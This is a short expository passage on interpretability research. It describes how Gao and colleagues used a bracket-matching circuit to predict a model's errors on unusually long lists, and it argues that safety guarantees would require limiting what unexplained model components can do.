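Researchers can test explanations on inputs chosen to break them. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used the bracket circuit to predict that the model would make a mistake on unusually long lists. They couldn't have predicted this from the words that activate a neuron, because the prediction depends on how the circuit's parts work together. They could think of trying longer lists, but to guarantee that a model is safe on inputs nobody has thought of, researchers would also need to limit what its unexplained parts can do.
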